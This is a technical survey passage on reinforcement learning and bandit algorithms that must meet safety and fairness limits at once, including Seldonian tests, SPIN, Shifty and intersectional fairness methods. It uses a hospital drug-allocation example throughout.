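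The remedy is to relax the rule for actions of similar quality. Under approximate-action fairness, a learner may favour an action as long as it is not worse than another by more than α. Jabbari and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, Fair-E³:

1. In a state with too little data, take random actions for a fixed number of steps and record the results.
2. In a state with enough data, rule out actions whose estimated long-term reward is clearly below the best.
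3. Using only the remaining actions, head for a state with too little data if the chance of reaching one soon is high enough. Otherwise, collect as much reward as possible.

The time required grows only polynomially with the number of states, but exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which reflects how far ahead the learner has to look. With two actions, this contributes a factor of about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm with this kind of fairness can avoid such exponential growth.

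Their rule also leaves out safety costs. Suppose patients in group B benefit from the drug at least as much as patients in group A. The rule then forbids the hospital from favouring group A. Because the safety limit caps group B's share at 30 per cent, the hospital would have to reduce group A's share to 30 per cent too. This is even stricter than the gap limit in the first table.

*A Regret Bound for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (A.R and Dukkipati, 2020) applies a similar rule to options whose average rewards drift slowly. Over T decisions, each average changes by less than T^(−κ) per step, and the learner must know κ. At each step t, the paper's algorithm, FAIR-UCBe, computes a confidence interval for each of the k options from at most about t^α/k of that option's latest results, where α is less than κ/2. It then picks at random from a group made up of the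 option whose interval has the highest upper end and every option linked to it by a chain of overlapping intervals.

Suppose three options have the intervals 0.70 to 0.80, 0.62 to 0.72 and 0.55 to 0.64. The first interval overlaps the second and the second overlaps the third, so the algorithm can't favour one option in either pair. It must therefore choose all three with equal probability, even though the first is almost certainly better than the third.

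An option outside this chain may improve without the algorithm noticing. With probability T^(−α/2), FAIR-UCBe therefore picks from all k options instead. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its dynamic regret grows at most as

k^(3/2) T^(1 − α/2)

Faster drift requires a smaller α, which means less usable data, more exploration and more regret. Under the paper's conditions on α, a run of a million decisions needs at least 6 per cent exploration if averages can drift by a millionth per step, and at least 34 per cent if they can drift by a thousandth. The fairness guarantee also weakens, allowing a failure probability of about 12 per cent with the slower drift and 69 per cent with the faster one. With ten options and an α of 0.4, the regret bound is uninformative until the learner has made more than 30 million decisions.

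Exploring every option is risky if one of them has become dangerous. A shield could block that option, but then the system would not detect whether the option had become safe again.

The same tension exists when the goal is a small gap between groups. Wen and colleagues propose exploring with a policy that is fair however the environment behaves. In their loan example, this means offering everyone a loan with the same probability, regardless of creditworthiness. A hospital that did the same would give the new drug to patients with weak kidneys as often as to everyone else. Exploring safely would require treating these patients differently, which this policy does not do.

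In the loan simulation, where the bank already knew how people's creditworthiness would develop, ignoring creditworthiness reduced the bank's reward only slightly. The reward was 10.00, compared with 10.40 for an optimised policy with a permitted gap of 0.10 and 10.43 for a policy without a fairness constraint, which had a gap of 0.42. But the theory allows the exploration phase to be extremely long. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires more than 400 billion episodes.

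*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead allows only policies whose gap is within the limit even under the least favourable estimates. Suppose a policy is estimated to cure 70 to 74 per cent of group A and 60 to 76 per cent of group B. The midpoints differ by only 4 points, but the true gap could be 14, so a limit of 10 would rule the policy out. Scarce data on group B therefore restrict the learner through both the safety bound and the fairness bound. The method also needs a starting policy that is known to be strictly fair. A hospital with both kinds of limit would need one that is also safe, and a mutation could make that policy unsafe, unfair or both.

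### Lowering service for the better-served group

The hospital can settle the conflict by treating 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. This is levelling down, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) defines as making a better-off group worse off solely to reduce a disparity, without benefiting the other group.

Their example is a system that misses more future cases of lung cancer among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first have it label more Black patients as high-risk, which also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms would be unacceptable, they can close it only by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, which makes the system miss more cancers without helping any Black patient.

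Fairness methods can unintentionally make a group worse off. A method that maximises accuracy under an equality constraint changes the decisions it is least sure about in both groups, since changing these reduces accuracy the least. Readers can't see the resulting loss in the better-off group if a report gives only the gap between the groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering detection rates in every group.

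The philosophical objection to levelling down is that a change can't be an improvement if it is better for nobody. Strict egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself, so the more equal outcome is better in at least one respect. They can still accept that it is worse overall, but a hospital choosing a policy needs an overall judgement. In medicine, where the loss may be a missed cancer, the objection seems very strong.

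The legal cases that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss also show that levelling down can insult the people who asked for equality. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971.

One of the two better arguments for levelling down concerns scarce resources and unjustified advantages. A college that has always spent far more on men's sport than on women's may be unable to raise women's funding to the same level, so a fair settlement may have to reduce men's funding. This argument does not apply to the hospital, because withholding the drug from group A does not make it safer for group B.

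The other argument is that withholding a benefit from people who already have it can create pressure to extend it to everyone. In response to a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the law. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly withhold good performance from a profitable group until a model works for everyone. In the hospital example, losing 350 patients might push the drug's manufacturer to find a safer version for group B. This pressure could justify a temporary reduction if a safer version is feasible and the delay does little harm to group A.

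Online advertising offers a documented case, although it involved no safety limit. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring the racial and gender mix of the people shown housing adverts closer to that of the people eligible to see them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025) ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, applying Meta's correction to one advert in each pair. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every advert without the correction missed the estimated eligible mix by more than 10 per cent, while every advert with it came within 10 per cent.

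But the correction reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost per person by 12.02 per cent. Imana and colleagues examined the effect on each group in six pairs for one advert, and in four of them the advert reached fewer people in both groups. The overall loss of reach is better established than this loss in both groups, because six pairs are weak evidence of how often that happens. The two versions of each advert also went to different audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed.

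The loss was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits the advertising budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement set targets for the audience mix but no minimum for the number of people reached. A minimum would have ruled out levelling down, although, as the hospital example shows, it can also make the requirements impossible to satisfy together.

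### Relaxing or ranking the limits

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with "minimum rate constraints", which require an acceptable level of service for every group. Under their proposal, one group may be made worse off only if that is necessary to make another better off. This suits cancer screening, where developers can detect more cancers by accepting more false alarms. But in the hospital, raising group B's share from 30 to 50 per cent would increase its reactions from 30 to 50 per 1,000 patients, so all the additional harm would fall on the people the minimum is meant to help.

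That may still be the right choice if the drug does enough good. The safety limit reflects a judgement about how many reactions are acceptable for each cure, and patients in group B might accept a higher risk if the hospital asked them. It would be wrong to relax the limit for their group without telling them.

If the conflict comes only from scarce data, the hospital could lower the confidence level instead. Group B has only 100 records, so to give it the same 65 per cent cap as group A, the hospital would have to use a 63 per cent confidence bound rather than a 95 per cent one. Group B would then have equal service but much less assurance that the service is safe.

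A simulation with real data shows that imposing a fairness requirement can substantially reduce safety. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used records from Broward County, Florida, to compare rules for detaining defendants before trial. Each rule detained 30 per cent of defendants and prevented as much violent crime as its fairness requirement allowed. They estimated that, under demographic parity, violent crime was at least 9 per cent higher than under a rule that considered only public safety, and at least 9 per cent of detainees were low-risk people whom that rule would have released. These estimates depend on recorded crime, which may be a biased measure of actual crime.

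The hospital can also rank its requirements in advance. Suppose safety comes first and the hospital would like to treat at least half of all patients. If the gap limit comes second, it treats 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. If the one-half minimum comes second, it treats 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. This 40-point gap is the smallest that the safety limit and the minimum allow. The hospital treats 300 more patients in group A under the second ranking than under the first.

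*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a combined rule that works like a ranking, in which equality applies only if it leaves no group worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (The printed sentence says "better off", which must be a slip, since the paper explains that the rule makes levelling down impossible.) *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar condition for healthcare, under which outcomes must not get worse for those who do best. After the mutation, either condition would keep group A at 75 per cent and leave a gap of 45 points, because group B's share can't safely rise.

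Ranking the requirements lets people debate priorities before an emergency and gives the system a rule to follow when it can't meet them all. But even a small gain in a higher-ranked requirement then outweighs any loss in a lower one. Suppose the hospital ranks safety first and the gap limit second, and the reaction rate in group B rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The hospital then has to treat 50 fewer patients in each group, which prevents about eight reactions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the drug helps, which isn't part of the ranking.

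### Collecting more data on group B

If the conflict comes from uncertainty, more data can remove it without making anyone worse off. With 2,500 recent records for group A, about 465 records for group B would bring the caps within 10 points of each other. The hospital could offer the drug to more of group B's patients within the cap or use recent records from other hospitals that face the same strain. Public health researchers sometimes oversample minorities to reduce uncertainty in the same way.

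Better information about each patient can be even more useful than data on more patients. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) recommends collecting this richer data and rejects deliberately making predictions less accurate for the group with better average outcomes. The paper argues that richer data can raise the decision-maker's return and encourage it to accept more applicants.

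This may help the hospital even if the true reaction rate in group B is 10 per cent. More records of the same kind would then only confirm the cap of 30 per cent. But suppose a fifth of the group has weak kidneys and a reaction rate of 42 per cent, while the rest have a rate of 2 per cent. With a kidney test, the hospital could treat only the other four fifths and expect 16 reactions per 1,000 members of group B. If it also treated 75 per cent of group A, it would meet the safety limit, the gap limit and a minimum of 50 per cent for each group.

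The patients with weak kidneys would still go without the drug, so the conflict is smaller but remains for them. They need a different treatment, and a fairness measure that compares only groups A and B would not show this.

Discarding the group labels is a poor substitute for better data. If the hospital pooled its records from two equally large groups, A and B, with reaction rates of 4 and 10 per cent, it would see a rate of 7 per cent and treat 43 per cent of everyone to stay within the limit of 30 reactions per 1,000 members. Both groups would be treated at the same rate, but group B would have 43 reactions per 1,000 members, well above the limit.

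## Which methods enforce safety and fairness together?

The Seldonian template, a general design for learning algorithms, can enforce a safety limit and a fairness limit together because it treats each as a test that a model has to pass before anyone uses it. The basic version assumes that the environment doesn't change. One extension keeps fairness limits valid when the mix of people changes, and another protects performance when the environment drifts slowly, but neither handles the other's case.

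### How the template works

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed the template and named it after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. For each limit i, the user supplies a measure gᵢ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and the highest acceptable probability δᵢ of such behaviour. An algorithm a, which turns data D into a model or policy a(D), then has to satisfy

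P( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

The hospital could write its two limits as follows:

g₁(π) = reaction rate − permitted rate

g₂(π) = | cure rate in group A − cure rate in group B | − permitted gap

Both have the same form, so fairness needs no machinery of its own. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
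3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound for each gᵢ.
4. Return the candidate if every bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The test needs separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some records will usually look safer on those records than it is.

Suppose the hospital permits serious reactions in 10 per cent of patients and a gap of 10 points in cure rates. It has held back the records of 400 patients from each group who received the doses that the candidate rule recommends:

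| | Estimate | 95 per cent upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions | 7% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Gap in cure rates (74% and 70%) | 4 points | 9.2 points | 10 points |

The rule passes both tests. With half as many records and the same estimates, the bound on the gap would be 11.4 points, so the hospital would get no solution. The bound on reactions would still be within its limit, at 9.1 per cent. Fairness is the harder test here because it compares two groups, each with only half the records.

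### Dividing the error probability

A hospital that wants at most a 5 per cent chance of error does not need to allot 2.5 per cent to each limit if the algorithm returns only rules that pass every test. A rule that breaks the fairness limit passes the fairness test with probability at most δ₂, whatever the result of the safety test. With both δs at 5 per cent, the chance of returning a rule that breaks either limit is therefore at most 5 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent between the limits would raise the bound on the gap to 10.2 points, and the hospital would needlessly reject the candidate.

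The allowed probability of error must be divided when a single limit depends on several separate bounds. If the hospital calculates an upper bound for group A's cure rate and a lower bound for group B's, each may be wrong with a probability of at most 2.5 per cent. The bounds are 78.3 and 65.5 per cent, so the gap could be as large as 12.8 points, and the candidate fails. Bounding the difference directly is better.

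The risk of error also adds up in a changing environment, because the hospital has to keep replacing its rule. Over twelve monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of approving an unacceptable rule, the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 60 per cent.

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to the rules that pass. If 100 candidates in a row were slightly over a limit, up to about five would pass on average, and every new rule the hospital adopted would be unacceptable.

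*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes such high-probability guarantees as conservative but useful against worst-case outcomes. It also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. A hospital that buys a finished model could still apply the test in step 3, but if the model failed, the hospital couldn't use it.

### Separate tests of fairness and safety

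Thomas and colleagues tested the template's fairness limits on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using scores on nine entrance exams to predict grades in the first three semesters of university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between the sexes within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95 per cent. In a second task, predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, they tried five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, and they did so without a large loss of accuracy. Two other fairness methods each violated at least one definition.

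The safety test used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the insulin dose before meals and was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than under the initial policy. It never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

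Thomas and colleagues present these experiments only as a proof of principle. Because they tested fairness and safety on different problems, the results don't show how often the algorithm finds a solution when both limits apply. The diabetes limit is also relative to the initial policy, so it offers little protection if that policy is dangerous.

### When the mix of people changes

In 2022, Giguere and colleagues introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for demographic shift, which is a change in how common different kinds of people are while people of each kind stay the same. According to Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere's team claimed that fairness limits still hold with high confidence after such a shift, and that with enough training data the model doesn't perform worse.

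Shifty needs information about the new population, such as the share of each age group, so that it can give more weight to test records from people who will be more common. Suppose the candidate rule cures 72 per cent of younger patients in group B and 62 per cent of older ones, and the share of older patients in the group rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Group B's cure rate falls from 70 to 67 per cent, and the estimated gap grows from 4 to 7 points. The upper bound rises more, from 9.2 to 13.1 points, because half of the new estimate for group B depends on only 80 older patients, and the candidate that passed before now fails. If a mutation also lowered the cure rate among older patients, the weights wouldn't correct for it.

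Independent tests support the claim about fairness better than the claim about performance. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Shifty's accuracy on Adult, a set of US census records, was up to 30 points lower than with ordinary training. When models trained on data from California were tested on other states, Shifty had the lowest unfairness but again lost a lot of accuracy. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, so a cautious test can favour models of little use.

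Shifty did better in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) than in the 2026 comparison. In the 2023 paper, it was given the exact distribution of the test data and chose from models trained by another fairness method. Its accuracy on COMPAS, a dataset of defendants, was about 65 per cent, compared with roughly 50 per cent in the 2026 comparison. The 2023 paper's own method, which trains a new model on corrected data, was fairer than Shifty, with similar or higher accuracy. The quality of the candidate models and of the information about the shift may therefore matter as much as Shifty's test.

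### When performance drifts

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extended the template to gradual drift. Their algorithm, SPIN, replaces a policy only if it is confident that the new one will perform at least as well in a given future episode:

P( future value of new policy ≥ future value of current policy ) ≥ 1 − α

A past average can mislead here. Suppose a candidate rule's cure rate fell steadily over twelve months from 79.5 to 68.5 per cent, while the current rule's stayed at 70. The candidate's average is 74 per cent, so a test that assumes a stable environment could lead to its adoption. If the trend continues, its cure rate next month will be only 67.5 per cent.

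SPIN therefore tests a forecast:

1. For each past episode, estimate how much reward the candidate would have earned. If the old policy chose the strong dose with probability 0.2 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.6, a record with a strong dose counts three times.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, refit the curve, and repeat this many times to find out how uncertain the forecast is. This method is called the wild bootstrap.
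4. Do the same for the current policy, and replace it only if the candidate's lower bound is above the current policy's upper bound.

Because the comparison depends on two bounds, each may be wrong with a probability of only α/2.

The weights in step 1 multiply over an episode. If a patient's weight is 3 at each of ten weekly decisions, that patient's record counts 59,049 times. A few patients can therefore dominate the estimate and give it high variance, which Chandak and colleagues name as a limitation.

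They assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, because a limit on how fast the dynamics change would be too weak. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, the discount γ is 0.99, and the transition probabilities from any state change by a total of at most 0.001 per episode. A policy's value can then change by up to 9.9 per episode. Values lie between −100 and 100, so over 21 episodes the allowed change exceeds the full range of values and no longer limits the forecast error.

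Two further assumptions are that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the drift doesn't depend on the learner's actions. Drug resistance would violate the second. Assuming a smooth trend also rules out sudden jumps, such as those caused by a new strain.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated system that recommends products to a user whose interests change with the seasons. The target was a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. The actual failure rates, in per cent, were:

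| Method | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

SPIN was much safer than the alternatives, but it missed its target at the two higher speeds. Its theorem guarantees the right failure rate only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and the algorithm reuses test data so that it needs fewer records.

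The test that ignores drift was least reliable when drift was slow. Fast drift makes rewards vary so much that this test rarely reaches the confidence needed to change the policy, whereas slow drift can look like no drift. A method designed for a fixed environment may therefore be unsafe even when the environment changes slowly.

Safety reduced the gains when the environment didn't change, with SPIN improving on the initial policy by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.85 for the test that ignores drift. With slow drift, SPIN improved more than that test, by 0.28 compared with 0.12. In a second simulation, of diabetes treatment, the two methods had similar gains, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target. This is encouraging because performance in that simulation doesn't always follow the kind of trend SPIN assumes.

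SPIN measures safety by reward and has no separate cost limit. If a mutation makes the current rule dangerous, an equally dangerous candidate would satisfy SPIN's guarantee.

### Forecasting both limits

Shifty and SPIN solve different problems, and neither forecasts a fairness gap. A hospital could combine the ideas by fitting one trend to the reaction rate and another to the difference in cure rates, then testing both forecasts.

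This would need far more data. A straight-line forecast from twelve months of records has a margin of error about 2.1 times that of an average over the same months. If the 800 records in the first example were spread evenly over a year and the forecasts equalled the old estimates, the upper bounds would rise to 10.2 per cent for reactions and 15.1 points for the gap. The candidate would then fail both tests. The hospital would need about 4.5 times as many records to regain its old precision, especially from group B if that group is small.

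"No solution found" would therefore be a common answer, and the hospital would have to keep using its current rule, which drift affects too.

### Fairness at every step

A treatment rule can treat two groups equally over a whole hospital stay but favour one of them in the first week, when treatment matters most. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) therefore require the fairness gap between groups to stay small at each step of an episode. Their algorithm maximises reward over the whole episode and can enforce either demographic parity or equal opportunity.

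After each batch of episodes, it estimates the transitions and rewards for each group from counts and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It then solves

maximise estimated reward subject to | estimated gap at step h | ≤ tolerance, for every h

The tolerance allows for errors in the estimates and shrinks as data come in. The problem isn't convex, so the researchers use a commercial solver to find approximate solutions.

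They prove that in episode k, the average gap over all steps is at most of order k^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes about eight times as many episodes. The average uses the absolute value of each gap, so opposite gaps in different weeks can't cancel out.

Deng and colleagues tested this in simulated lending based on the credit scores of Black and non-Hispanic white Americans. Episodes had eight steps, and the last policy update came after 262,144 episodes. At the same reward for the lender, their method produced smaller gaps than one that subtracts a fairness penalty from the reward. The theory guarantees almost nothing here, because even without its constant, the bound is still about 0.97 after all those episodes, and the largest possible gap is 1.

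The method assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed, and two of its other requirements make it hard to combine with a safety limit. First, every state must be able to follow every other state, but no other state can follow death. Second, in episode k the policy must give everyone the favourable decision with a probability of at least k^(−1/3). If that decision is the strong dose, the minimum is still 10 per cent in episode 1,000, even for patients with weak kidneys, who face a 42 per cent risk of a serious reaction. A shield that blocked these doses would prevent the harm but violate the conditions of the proof.

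### Overlapping groups

Separate limits for women and for older people don't necessarily protect older women. With d yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^d intersecting groups, or about a million if d is 20. A separate dual variable for each group would make primal-dual learning impractical.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, avoid listing all the groups. Let V^g(π) be the reward that goes to members of group g. They maximise total reward subject to

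V^g(π) ≥ m for every group g

where m is a minimum. The method is a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round of the simplest version, FairFictRL:

1. The regulator finds the group that falls furthest below m under the average of the learner's past policies. It gives this group a weight of C and all others zero. If every group has at least m, all weights are zero.
2. The learner finds the best policy for a modified reward, in which a cure counts once plus the average past weight of each group the patient belongs to.

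Suppose m is 4 cures and three groups have 6, 3 and 5 cures. If C is 25, the regulator gives the second group a weight of 25. If the average weight were also 25, each cure in this group would count 26 times in the learner's reward.

FairFictRL approaches the best solution in the long run, but nobody has proved that it does so quickly. Two other versions reach a near-optimal solution in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and the logarithm of a million is only about 14. But the constants are so large that the formula for small problems requires about 2 trillion rounds with ten states, C at 25 and a permitted average regret of 0.1 for the regulator.

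The solution is a mix of policies that meets the minimum on average, so one policy in the mix might neglect group A and another group B. Eaton and colleagues can prevent this by counting only shortfalls, just as positive violation counts only breaches.

Setting a minimum reward for each group also avoids levelling down. If some policy could give every group the same reward, the policy with the highest possible minimum would give each group at least that much. But the reward here is a group's total, not an average per member, so a group with 1 per cent of the patients can't receive 4 per cent of all cures if each cured patient counts once. Each group therefore needs a minimum suited to its size, which the framework allows.

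In a small experiment, an agent moved around a network with three groups of nodes, where nodes with more connections gave more reward. Without a required minimum for each group, the agent stayed in the richest group and earned up to 0.3 per step. FairFictRL brought every group up to the required 0.04 within a few rounds. If we ignore time spent moving, the agent must take 40 per cent of its steps in the poorest group and 20 per cent in the middle one to do this, which lowers the total reward from 0.30 to 0.20. The experiment shows how much a minimum can reduce total reward, but it doesn't test the method's main advantage because the three groups didn't overlap.

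A safety limit could also be added to the game between the learner and the regulator, because an expected cost is linear in the mix of policies, as the framework requires. The regulator could then put its weight on whichever limit the learner violates most. However, the theory assumes a fixed environment.

### An application to blood pressure

In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is similar outcomes for similar patients. The algorithm plans treatment for high blood pressure, and its results come from a model of a large part of the US adult population. It works as follows:

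1. Group patients by their risk of cardiovascular disease.
2. Learn a treatment policy for each patient, and find the patient in each group with the best expected outcome.
3. Retrain with a penalty on differences between the outcome distributions of patients in the same group.
4. Move each patient's predicted distribution to within a set distance of the best patient's.

Patients gained more quality-adjusted life years than with other reinforcement learning methods, and the gains were more consistent.

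The paper presents this consistency as an alternative to limiting a separate cost such as side effects. A hospital would still need a safety limit, because outcomes can be equally good on balance for every patient while serious reactions remain too common. The method also doesn't limit differences between risk groups, and a patient who responds poorly to every drug can't match the outcome of the patient who does best by taking the same treatment.

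The paper describes its penalty as using the 2-Wasserstein distance between distributions, but the printed formula is for the Cramér distance. If one patient is certain to gain 10 years and another 26, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 16 and the Cramér distance is 4. Training therefore penalizes large differences between patients less than the description suggests.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Safety limit | Fairness limit | Change over time | Guarantee |
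|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Each limit holds with a chosen probability |
| Shifty | Not tested | Yes | Mix of people | Limit holds with a chosen probability |
| SPIN | No worse than the current policy | No | Smooth drift | Chosen probability, in the long run |
| Deng and colleagues | No | Gap at every step | No | Gap shrinks with experience |
| Eaton and colleagues | Could be added | Minimum for every group | No | Near-optimal mix of policies |
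| *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* | No | Similar outcomes within risk groups | No | Training converges |
| FairSAOML | No | Yes | Yes | Total violation in every interval |
| *Beyond Slater's Condition* | Yes | If written as a cost | Rewards and costs | Cumulative violation |

None of these methods has been shown to work with all four properties at once. The nearest in theory is the algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition*, by Stradi and colleagues, which accepts several constraints and lets an adversary change the costs. Demographic parity can be one of them. If p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all patients, the hospital can assign each treated patient a cost of

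1/p_A in group A, or −1/p_B in group B

The expected cost per patient is then the difference between the groups' treatment rates. A second constraint with the signs reversed limits gaps in the other direction.

This generality would weaken the hospital's guarantees in two ways. If costs change adversarially, the guarantee covers only cumulative violation. The guaranteed reward is also very low. If group B makes up a tenth of all patients, the costs range from −10 to about 1.1, so a permitted gap of 10 points is only about 1 per cent of that range. The feasibility margin and the guaranteed share of the best possible reward are then each at most 1 per cent.

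The transition probabilities must also stay fixed, including the chance that the next patient belongs to group B. The method could therefore handle a mutation that makes a drug more dangerous, but not a change in the mix of patients, which Shifty covers.

A Seldonian test with forecasts for both limits is probably the more practical choice for a hospital whose conditions change slowly. It checks each proposed rule separately, and if a test fails, the hospital can see which limit it couldn't verify. After an abrupt change, the hospital would have to discard the old test records and rely on its fallback until it had collected enough new records from both groups.
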